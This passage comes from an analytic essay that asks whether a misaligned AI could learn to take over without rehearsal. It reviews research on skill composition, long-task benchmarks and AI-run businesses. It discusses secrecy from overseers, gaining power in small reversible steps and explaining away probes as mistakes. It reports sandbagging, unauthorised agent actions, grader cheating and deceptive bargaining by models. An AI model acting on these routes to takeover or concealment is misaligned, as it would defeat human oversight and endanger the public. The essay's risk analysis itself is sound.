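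On transformative problems, the trained model often scored zero. In one case, training lowered accuracy on unusual matrix problems from 70% to 40% while raising it on ordinary ones. AI systems have since solved important open problems in mathematics, so the zeros reflect a small model and narrow training more than any general limit of AI. But the matrix result shows that practising the usual method can make a model worse at noticing when it needs a different one.

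Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, got a more encouraging result by changing what the model practised. They invented rules for transforming strings of text, so that the model couldn't have seen the tasks before. They first taught it the individual rules, then used reinforcement learning on problems that required applying one rule to the result of another. The model learned to handle pairs of rules it had never seen combined, and chains longer than any in training. It could also combine skills in a different task if it already knew the individual skills that task required. Ordinary training to predict text, using the same data, produced none of these abilities.

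But the model had to practise combining rules. When Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning on single rules only, the model became excellent at those rules but still failed to combine them. This fits the *OMEGA* result, since Sun and colleagues had deliberately left every combined problem out of training. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used the same 24 text rules, added ten ways of routing results between them, and again found that reinforcement learning substantially improved accuracy on unseen combinations.

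*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to ordinary mathematical problems by joining them in pairs, so that a model needed the answer to the first before it could solve the second. Models trained on these pairs then attempted chains of three:

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy without training on pairs | Accuracy with training on pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
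| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

Practice at combining skills can't replace learning each skill first. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) studied questions that require a model to combine facts it has memorised with new facts in the prompt. Reinforcement learning taught a small model to do this only if the model had already learned to use each kind of fact separately.

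He, Li and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison so far in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They gave models simple bookkeeping tasks, such as inserting an item into a list or deleting one. Some models practised single operations while others practised whole sequences, for the same number of training steps. Practising sequences improved performance on both sequences and single operations. Practising single operations often improved performance on those operations but helped little with sequences, and helped least when a sequence mixed insertions with deletions.

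The difference was largest when a job had separate branches whose results the model had to combine at the end. All the models were nearly perfect at the individual operations. But as the jobs grew, the models that had practised only single operations soon fell to almost zero on whole jobs, and even the models that had practised whole jobs became much worse. A takeover would have this branching structure, because the money, the allies and the technical work would all have to be ready for the same final step.

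He and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the difference. Let ε be a model's error rate on single operations, in the situations where it practised them. Then its chance of failing at a whole job has an upper limit:

P(failure) ≤ C × ε

Here C measures how much more often the model meets particular situations in the job than it did in practice. C can't be smaller than the number of steps, so with 20 steps and a 1% error rate, the best guarantee is a failure rate of at most 20%. If some situation is five times as common in the job as it was in practice, C is at least 100 and the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. If a situation never came up in practice, there is no limit to calculate. This is a worst case, and a model that has properly understood an operation may well perform it correctly in a new situation. But it explains why even a perfect record on the separate skills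 can't rule out failure when the job combines them.

Combining skills is also difficult because a model must choose the right one at each step. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025), success depended heavily on whether models could match each skill to the step that needed it. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning can teach this. It studied arithmetic puzzles that a model could solve by working either forwards or backwards, with one direction much easier for each type of puzzle. Models that had seen only one method levelled off at 50–60% on the harder puzzles, while those that had seen both, mixed at random, learned which to use and reached at least 95%. In these experiments, no model was seen to invent a method that was missing from its earlier training.

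Most of these experiments used small models and tasks with answers that a computer can check, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to today's leading systems, but the pattern is still informative. A model that has practised skills only in isolation is often bad at combining them, but one that has practised some combinations can manage others. Models need this ability because six skills arranged in ten steps allow about 60 million sequences, too many to train on each. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), the ability was uneven. Models solved number puzzles with structures they had never seen, but remained unreliable on certain lopsided ones.

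The sceptic is therefore right that practising the parts separately isn't enough, but an AI might not need to practise a takeover itself. Practising other tasks that combine skills might be enough. He and colleagues found the same pattern in a small trial with software tools, where practice at making one call at a time did not carry over well to requests that needed several. They recommend that developers train on complete tasks. A company that wants an AI to run projects will therefore teach it to combine skills, whether or not anyone is thinking about takeover.

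### What only the whole requires

A takeover would also need abilities that none of its parts requires on its own. The AI would have to decide when to act, keep every part secret at once, and change the rest of the plan when one part fails. It could be excellent at persuasion, security and finance and still have no experience of doing these things. Experience of other large projects would help only if those projects had required the same abilities.

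Timing is the easiest of these to learn from legitimate work. Product launches and construction projects need many things to be ready at the same time, and a company bidding for a rival has to decide when to act, knowing its opponents will respond. An AI that managed such projects would learn how delays spread and how much slack to leave. It would still have to judge when its human opponents were least able to stop it, but that is more a judgement about particular people and institutions than a separate skill.

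Ordinary work also gives a lot of practice at recovering from failure, because suppliers go bankrupt and computer systems crash. But the normal response is to tell people and ask for help, as when an airline whose booking system fails calls the supplier and warns its passengers. An AI whose secret plan had gone wrong could not safely tell people or ask for help, and hurried changes to the rest of the plan might expose it. So practice at recovery would carry over only partly, mostly because of the need for secrecy.

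Keeping a whole plan secret is harder than keeping any one part secret. Suppose a plan has six parts, each with an independent 5% chance of being discovered every month. The chance that all six stay secret for a year is 0.95^72, or about 2.5%. Even with a monthly risk of 1%, it is just under 50%. Finding one part may also lead investigators to the others, whereas in an ordinary project the failure of one supplier doesn't usually expose the rest.

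An AI could learn how to limit what each person knows and avoid drawing attention from large, legitimate projects that people keep secret. Companies negotiate mergers in private, and professional security testers try to break into a client's network without its staff noticing. But someone in authority has approved these projects, so the merger team can consult its lawyers, and a tester who causes damage by accident can call the client. A misaligned AI would have to hide its plan from the people who assign its work, read its records and can retrain it.

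DeepMind's researchers think a model would need stealth on a par with the best humans to cause severe harm through sabotage, but only a basic awareness of its own situation. I can't think of any peaceful job that trains that kind of stealth. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, the model passed 1 of 4 stealth challenges and 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges. Those scores are a year old, and newer models may do better. Passing such a test doesn't give a model practice unless its developers then train it on the results.

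An AI might learn concealment by accident if training penalised only the misbehaviour that people noticed. AISI has confirmed that some models, when told to, can underperform on a test subtly enough to be hard to detect. It also searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no model whose written reasoning discussed underperforming without being told to, though this method could miss a model that didn't write such reasoning down.

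In 2026 AISI disclosed that, during a routine security test, AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action directed at real people and organisations. This is closer to practising hostile action than anything in an ordinary office job. But AISI noticed and investigated it, so it is not an example of an AI learning to stay hidden.

Peaceful work also gives an AI little practice at holding power against open resistance. A manager can rely on contracts because courts enforce them, and employees generally follow instructions because the company has a recognised right to give them. Once people knew that an AI was trying to take over, courts would stop enforcing its agreements and some of its helpers would change sides. It would have to keep the others working while governments tried to shut it down. Criminal gangs and rebel armies learn to do this through experience, but an AI doing legitimate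 work would always have the law and its employer behind it.

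## How well do AI systems handle long tasks they have never met?

An AI would have to do parts of a takeover zero-shot, meaning without having seen examples of those particular tasks or practised them, however much ordinary work it had done. Several tests now measure how well AI does whole jobs it hasn't seen before. None of them is much like a takeover, but they differ usefully in how new the jobs are and how much the AI can find out about whether it is succeeding while it works.

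### Tasks a computer can mark

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers pay skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and average the times of those who succeed. They then run the AI six times on each task and fit a curve of this form:

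P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks the AI can manage, not how long it can work unattended. On tasks it completes, the AI is usually several times faster than a person.

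Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR keeps some of them private, so a model is unlikely to have seen those exact problems, but the kind of work is very familiar to it. The AI also gets plenty of feedback, because it can run its code, read the error messages and try again. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems.

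The length of tasks that AI systems can finish, measured by how long a person would take, has grown quickly. In January 2026 the longest that METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

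The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. A tenfold increase in the time horizon also isn't equally hard at every length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

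Cheating makes the figures even harder to interpret. In June, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours when it counted runs in which the model broke the rules as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. The lower figure is the better guide for forecasting takeover, because a model that tricks an automatic grader hasn't done the work.

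An average success rate of 50% can also combine very different rates on individual tasks. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An AI considering a particular project would benefit from knowing which group the project belonged to.

If the horizon is now 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 2,000 hours, about one person's working year, in 20 months. It is much harder to estimate the chance that today's AI would complete a project that long. If the AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long as its horizon, METR's curve puts that chance at about 3%. But if the AI ran the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, its chance would halve every 40 hours and would be about one in a quadrillion by the end. Nobody can say which estimate is closer without testing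 AI on many tasks of that length, and a takeover might need thousands of working years.

### Work that people have to judge

Most jobs have no automatic grader. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and that it scores substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that clients had already paid people to do, in fields such as architecture, video production and game development. The agent receives the brief and hands in finished work, and people judge whether it is at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, while the other models listed there scored between 18% and 21%.

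Each project is new to the agent, but a person has already completed it and there is plenty of similar work online. The agent can get some feedback by opening its own files and looking for faults, but it has no client to tell it that the second bedroom is too small. Only finished projects count, so the agent has to combine its skills as well as have them, which the experiments on skill composition suggest is hard. The rise from one finished project in forty to two in five is the best evidence that AI is learning to combine them.

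*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on jobs that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, as the staff do, and were held to the standard that Epoch expects of people. In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the marking scheme.

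*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

An AI that scores 82% without fully succeeding at any task may still be very useful to an employer, because a colleague can fix the rest. A misaligned AI attempting takeover would have no colleague to do that, unless other AIs or human allies helped. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This miscalibration would be dangerous for an AI planning a takeover, because it would have to recognise a bad plan before using it.

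METR's November update supports the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models a year ago were clearly below it.

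AI companies see a similar gap in their internal work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents do less well on work from employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tries to measure the difference. It estimates from benchmark scores that the best models of September should have a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

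These ratios probably exaggerate the gap. The 26.7 hours is extrapolated from a different index, and when Naam uses the same models on both sides, the gaps shrink to 33 and 41 times. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible. If more than one in five of an employee's requests can't be done as stated, no model will reach 80% success on them. Even so, a gap this large is hard to explain entirely in these ways, and it suggests that a model with a horizon of a working week on METR's tasks can't necessarily handle week-long tasks of other kinds.

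### Games without instructions

Freelance projects and office work are familiar kinds of tasks, even when the details are new. The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to remove that familiarity. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a series of small turn-based games that a system enters with no instructions and no text. The system has to discover what its actions do, infer the goal, and plan how to reach it. Outside knowledge hardly helps, apart from the basic ideas about the world that everyone has.

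As a group, people can solve 100% of the games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says that at least two people, and usually many more, independently beat each game, and that the designers revised or dropped games that proved too difficult. They tested about 500 members of the public who weren't selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

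A system's score depends on how its number of actions compares with that baseline. The technology site The Decoder points out that the formula squares the ratio, so a system that takes ten times as many actions as a person to complete a level gets about 1% of the credit. A system can therefore complete some levels and still score near zero.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The next generation did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up.

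The lower score comes from a standard set-up in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's own set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's set-up at the lowest reasoning setting, but at most 62.7% with the standard set-up, even with more reasoning. An AI running a long campaign might similarly benefit more from retaining what it had learned than from reasoning more at each step.

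In one run with OpenAI's set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Training it took an enormous amount of data, but once trained it could learn an unfamiliar game from less experience than a person needs. This weakens the sceptic's case that AI learns too slowly to succeed in only a few attempts.

Astra turned each game into a small world model, writing down objects, rules and plans in a shorthand it had invented. In another set-up, where it could run code, it faced a maze with guards and moving patrols. It first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat, modelled the patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. This is a clear example of an AI building its own accurate model of a situation it had never met, which bears on a question sceptics often ask about where such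 a model would come from.

But these games are convenient in most of the same ways as chess. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, the player sees the result immediately, and a wasted action reduces efficiency only slightly. ARC Prize says the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

### Problems nobody had solved

People can beat every game in ARC-AGI-3. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are harder to reconcile with the claim that AI can't do what has never been done.

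In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that, if P and NP are different, then for many optimisation problems no efficient method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. AI also does well on a broader set of very difficult problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark.

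No model could have copied these proofs, because nobody had written them. The training data could contain failed attempts, related results and many other proofs, and the models needed no more than that to succeed. Like AlphaZero, they succeeded without earlier successes to copy, so a sceptic about AI takeover needs to explain what mathematics has that takeover lacks.

The most important difference is checking. Suppose a proof has 500 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. If it can't check its work, its chance of getting all 500 right is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If it can check each step and redo the bad ones, it will almost certainly finish, after about five extra attempts in total. Proof checkers such as Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, make this possible. (Finding the central idea is harder than filling in the steps, but the model can test ideas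 too, by trying to prove what they would imply.)

No tool can check a takeover plan the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. The AI could check some parts, such as whether a piece of code runs, but not whether an official will keep a promise.

Failed attempts at a proof also use up nothing but computing time, and the public rarely hears about them because companies announce only the problems their models solve. This makes it hard to tell how often a model succeeds when it tries to prove something new. That success rate would be the important number for takeover, because the AI might not be able to discard a failed attempt and try again.

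Success in proving a theorem is also exactly defined. An AI seeking lasting control would first have to decide how much control was enough, and it could be wrong about that too.

### Novelty and feedback

The table below sorts these results by how new the task is and how much free feedback the AI gets. Feedback is free if getting it doesn't use up the AI's chance of success, put anyone on guard or do lasting damage.

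| How new the task is | Plenty of free feedback | Little free feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar kind of work | METR's software tasks: half of those that take a person about a week | Remote Labor Index: 41.3% of projects. Epoch AI's staff tasks: none up to standard |
| New to the AI, but people can do it | ARC-AGI-3: 62.7% or 99.9% | METR's evaluation design: none useful |
| Nobody has ever done it | The proofs of 2026 | **Takeover:** almost no evidence |

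The boundaries are rough. For instance, a freelance project offers more feedback than evaluation design. The scores are also on different scales. Forecasting contests don't fit in the table because a forecast is a single answer, not a long task.

Still, the pattern is fairly clear. AI does well on the tasks in the left-hand column, even those nobody had done before, but struggles with those in the right-hand column, even routine office work. A lack of feedback seems to be a bigger obstacle than a lack of precedent, so sceptics would have a stronger argument if they stressed that an AI couldn't check its progress towards takeover, rather than that nobody has taken over before.

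The difference between the columns may arise because the AI needs feedback while it works to catch its own errors, or because developers find it easier to train AI on tasks a computer can mark. Epoch AI studied whether progress has sped up and found the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies had targeted and where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy.

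If the gap comes mainly from training, it could close as developers learn to train AI on work that people have to judge. The rise in the Remote Labor Index suggests that this may already be happening. If the AI needs feedback during the task, better training would help less, because an AI plotting a takeover still couldn't see whether its plan was working. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that this feedback matters a lot, since Astra discovered the rules by acting and watching what happened. Both explanations are probably partly right, and an AI attempting a takeover would lack feedback both in training and during the attempt.

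The bottom right-hand cell is nearly empty because filling it would require researchers to give an AI an unprecedented project in the real world, let it work for months or years without correction, and repeat this often enough to estimate a success rate. The nearest results come from the cell above, on designing new evaluations, and from Epoch AI's tests of research planning. Both are discouraging for an AI that wanted to take over. But the tests are small, the models are improving, and designing a good evaluation is quite different from overpowering a government.

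None of the tests in the table includes an opponent who is trying to make the AI fail. METR's tasks don't become harder when a model starts to solve them, and nobody sabotages the freelance projects. An AI attempting takeover would face such opponents, so even the results on the right probably overstate how well it would do.

### Resemblance to the training data

A sceptic could reply that AI does well on these tests only because the tasks resemble its training data. That resemblance clearly helps with METR's software tasks and the freelance projects, and it might even help with ARC-AGI-3. The foundation has published 25 of the games, and developers could have trained models on thousands of similar ones, which would help to explain how scores rose from below 1% to almost 100% within a year.

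However, a model can't learn the rules of an unseen game by practising on similar ones, and Astra got its scores on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. The objection is even weaker against the proofs. Proving the Unique Games Conjecture needed a construction that Moshkovitz had not seen in years of work on the problem. The new proof does resemble old proofs, because it uses the same language and rules of logic, but if such a loose resemblance is enough for success, the sceptic can no longer say that an AI has nothing relevant to learn from.

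People who worry about takeover can then make the opposite objection, that if a new proof resembles old proofs, a takeover also resembles things in the training data. It would consist of negotiating, writing code, moving money and managing people, so on this view it is an unusually large collection of old tasks rather than a new one.

Resemblance of this kind is of limited help. Planning a research project and designing a chart are among the most familiar tasks for a language model, yet the leading systems fell short of Epoch AI's standard on every such task. If takeover is a familiar kind of work after all, it belongs in the top right-hand cell of the table instead of the bottom right-hand one. For work in that cell, the best model now matches a professional on two in five freelance projects, up from one in forty a year earlier. That rate is still a poor basis for a plan that may allow only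 one attempt.

Familiarity doesn't move takeover into the left-hand column of the table, where AI has done best. To move it there, the AI would need to get feedback without being detected, most obviously by finding steps small enough to try safely.

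## Could an AI learn by gaining power in small, reversible steps?

An AI that couldn't rehearse a takeover might instead learn while gradually gaining power. It would start with a small request, such as access to another database, watch how people reacted, and ask for slightly more next time. Each step would look like ordinary work, and if anyone objected, the AI could apologise and return to its previous work. After enough steps, it might have a great deal of power and plenty of experience of how people respond when an AI gains it.

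This reply challenges two premises of the missing rehearsal argument. Contrary to the third premise, the AI would generate its own examples, and its failures would be too small to attract the punishment predicted in the fourth.

### Salami tactics

The idea of gaining power in small steps is older than AI. According to *Salami Tactics* (2021), by Richard Maass, the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed in the late 1940s to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon larger and larger parts of their own party, like slices of a salami. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the method in *The Art of Commitment*, part of a 1966 book on military strategy, with a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades about, going a little deeper whenever his parents hesitate. Soon they are telling him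 not to swim too far out.

Schelling thought this works because commitments to resist are vague about details. No country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over its border, so there is some threshold below which it won't react, and usually nobody knows exactly where it is. An intruder can look for that threshold with a small trespass, which sets a precedent if nobody resists. If someone does, the intruder can say it was an accident and avoid both retaliation and the embarrassment of backing down.

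Salami tactics are therefore a way of gaining information as well as territory. But Schelling warned that they don't always work. He thought the Soviet Union had used them in Cuba for a long time, apparently without realising that American tolerance had a limit. The Soviets hadn't learned where that limit was from a long run of successful probes. The Korean War may also have begun as an incident that its planners hoped was too small to provoke the United States.

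Maass finds that salami tactics are more attractive when retaliation would do a lot of damage, when the victim is unlikely to reverse the gains, and when small gains are easy to seize. The first two conditions are unlikely to hold for a newly deployed AI, because its developer can withdraw it or cancel its access with little disruption. Both become more likely if institutions such as banks and hospitals come to rely on the AI, so it would do better to wait until then to use these tactics.

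### Losing control without a decisive strike

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how such dependence could develop. In his account, influence-seeking AI systems at first gain influence mostly by being useful and looking harmless. They earn money for their owners and give policy advice that seems reasonable, so people consult them more often. Occasionally one of them misbehaves openly. Meanwhile, society comes to depend so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. From then on the systems have less reason to cooperate, and a war or natural disaster might set off a cascade of failures. People could also lose control without a visible catastrophe, for example if military leaders gave an order and the automated forces ignored it.

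On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared this to delegating the world's work to 100 billion new employees. People would eventually be unable to reverse the change, because almost all of the workers would be AIs that didn't want it reversed.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) goes further and argues that people could lose control even if no AI tried to take it. The economy mostly serves people because it depends on them as customers and workers. Consumer spending is around 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. If AI replaces the workers, people lose their wages and the power to strike, and companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't. Governments could also become less responsive to people, since a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. People might even get richer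 while this was happening.

The missing rehearsal argument offers almost no reassurance about this scenario, because the trial and error happens through competition. Thousands of companies hand over slightly more of their decisions to AI, and others copy the ones that do well. No AI has to understand where the process leads. It is less certain that the process would run to the end. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises two of these gradual accounts, points out that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

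But gradual disempowerment doesn't explain how a misaligned AI could learn to take over. It may not be a takeover at all, because people might agree to every step and object only to the result. Christiano's influence-seeking systems are closer to what the sceptic has in mind, since they would have to judge how much they could get away with. They could learn this from small steps only if each step gave informative feedback, they retained the lesson, they could undo the step or explain it away, and lessons from small steps held for large ones.

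### What a step reveals

An AI running an ordinary business gets plenty of feedback. Andon Labs, which tests AI by having it run real businesses, opened an AI-run cafe in Stockholm in 2026. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the AI manager ordered 120 eggs although the cafe had no stove. When the staff objected, the AI suggested using a high-speed oven, and the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its stranger purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

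People corrected the AI freely because they knew what it was trying to do. An AI secretly seeking power would learn much less from each step. If it asked for access and got it, it wouldn't know whether people had hesitated or how much more they would have allowed. It would learn more about the limit from a refusal, but a refused request would also be more likely to draw attention. If nobody responded, it couldn't tell whether nobody had noticed or somebody had noticed and decided to keep watching.

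In the talk *Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs founder Petersson describes asking the same cafe's manager, by then OpenAI's GPT-5.5, to justify the opening hours. The AI studied the sales records and concluded that the hours were ideal because there had never been any sales outside them, when the cafe was closed. An AI that had taken only small steps could make the same mistake by concluding from the lack of opposition that people wouldn't oppose large ones. A more careful AI would notice the gap in its data, but it could fill the gap only by taking a larger step.

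Business gives an AI some experience of rivals. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. Petersson describes another agent that bargained by inventing a cheaper offer from a different supplier. An AI could therefore learn something about deception from commercial work, even if nobody asked it to deceive. But the competitors in the simulation were other AIs, and they couldn't shut each other down.

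### Keeping the lesson

An AI could keep what it learns in three places. The quickest to use is the conversation. A model can draw on earlier text to notice a mistake and avoid repeating it, without any change to its weights. GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of ARC Prize's unfamiliar games this way. The lesson lasts only while it remains in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once.

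Written memory lasts longer. The model saves notes and reads them later, which works if it writes down the right lesson, finds it when it matters and acts on it. The third place is the weights. Further training can turn experience into a skill the model uses without a reminder, but the developer normally decides when to train and what to reward.

In trials of AI-run businesses, models have had a lot of trouble with written memory. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office in 2025. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and let staff talk it into discounts. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all the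 customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

By December the shop was doing much better and rarely had a loss-making week. By then Anthropic had changed the model twice, added software for keeping track of customers and costs, and made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic found this last change among the most useful, and compares such procedures to institutional memory. Mistakes did lead to improvements, but largely because people noticed them and changed the system. It is hard to tell how much Claudius itself contributed.

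Forgetting was still a problem in 2026. Luna, the AI manager of Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written, and someone had to remind it.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests whether models can run a simulated vending machine for a year. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200. Andon Labs estimates, as quoted by Epoch AI, that a good human strategy would make roughly $63,000, about four times Astra's average. These scores show that models can now keep a simulated business going for a long time, but they don't measure how much the models learn. A model might do well because it started with good habits. A better test of learning would give a model its notes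 from the first year and measure whether it earned more in the second.

Some evidence suggests that training matters more than experience on the job. Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse on the benchmark than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, which puzzled Andon Labs. Petersson attributes the drop to Anthropic removing a part of the training intended to develop business skills. If he is right, a developer can remove an AI's commercial skill from one version to the next without the AI's agreement.

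These trials suggest that continual learning was still rudimentary in 2026, at least in business. The AIs could consult their own records, but the more lasting improvements came when people supplied a new model, better tools or stricter procedures. Future systems may well learn from their own work by updating their weights. That would help an AI doing ordinary management more than one secretly plotting a takeover, because the developer would still choose what to reward. Keeping notes would also be risky for the plotting AI, since a useful record of how people react to its attempts to gain power would also be evidence against it.

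*AI Takeover Scenario with Scaled LLMs*, a fictional account, avoids this difficulty by having a company continue to train its AI while the AI runs a real business with little supervision. Training reinforces the AI's small, harmful successes, and the AI repeats them on a larger scale. A commenter objected that the developers would watch the AI closely once they deployed it. The author replied that engineers do sometimes leave a training run unattended for a day. The story fairly illustrates how an AI could retain lessons nobody meant to teach it, but only if its developers keep training it and barely monitor it.

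### Undoing a step

A step could be reversible by the AI itself or by other people. To learn, an AI needs steps that it can reverse itself, but these leave it with little lasting power. At some point it would have to start making gains that other people can't reverse.

A step is easier to explain away, at least for now, because AI systems make so many innocent mistakes. For a time, Claudius told customers to send their payments to an account that didn't exist. This would have looked like attempted fraud if a human shopkeeper had done it, but Anthropic attributed it to hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. This excuse will become less convincing as AI becomes more reliable, and it is already less convincing when the mistakes keep benefiting the AI.

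An AI might be replaced even if people accept its innocent explanation. Andon Labs replaced the Gemini model running its Stockholm cafe after it lost money and, among other things, agreed to a 99% discount, though nobody had accused it of plotting. A human employee who persuades the boss that something was an honest mistake usually gets to learn from it, but a company can respond to an AI's honest mistake by switching to a different model.

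### From small steps to large ones

Small steps can prepare a system for large ones. As self-driving cars improved, developers could test them in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving them further. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares this cycle to AlphaZero's games against itself. The process took AlphaZero a few hours but took self-driving cars more than two decades, because safety limited how much developers could scale up each round of testing.

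The cars' developers could openly study every mistake, an advantage that an AI plotting in secret would lack. The cars also did much the same thing in each round, only in harder conditions, whereas a campaign for power may become a different kind of task as it grows. Officials who are happy to let an AI manage one budget might react differently once they realised it controlled most of the budgets in their department.

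Running a whole business has already proved harder for an AI than the tasks that make it up. According to *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, Axel Backlund, Petersson's co-founder, thinks Luna can buy stock, set prices and find staff, but may lack something more strategic. The shop had taken in only $2,000 by then. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) repeated a report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Many new shops fail under human managers too, so this case adds only a little evidence to the experiments in which models had each skill but still failed at whole jobs.

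Sceptics can also point out that small steps give no practice at the final move, which is openly refusing an order or resisting a shutdown, so an AI could still have only one chance to take over. In Christiano's scenario, this move is easier because people have few ways to fight back by then, but the systems still have to make it, and to judge correctly that people can no longer regain control.

### The cost of caution

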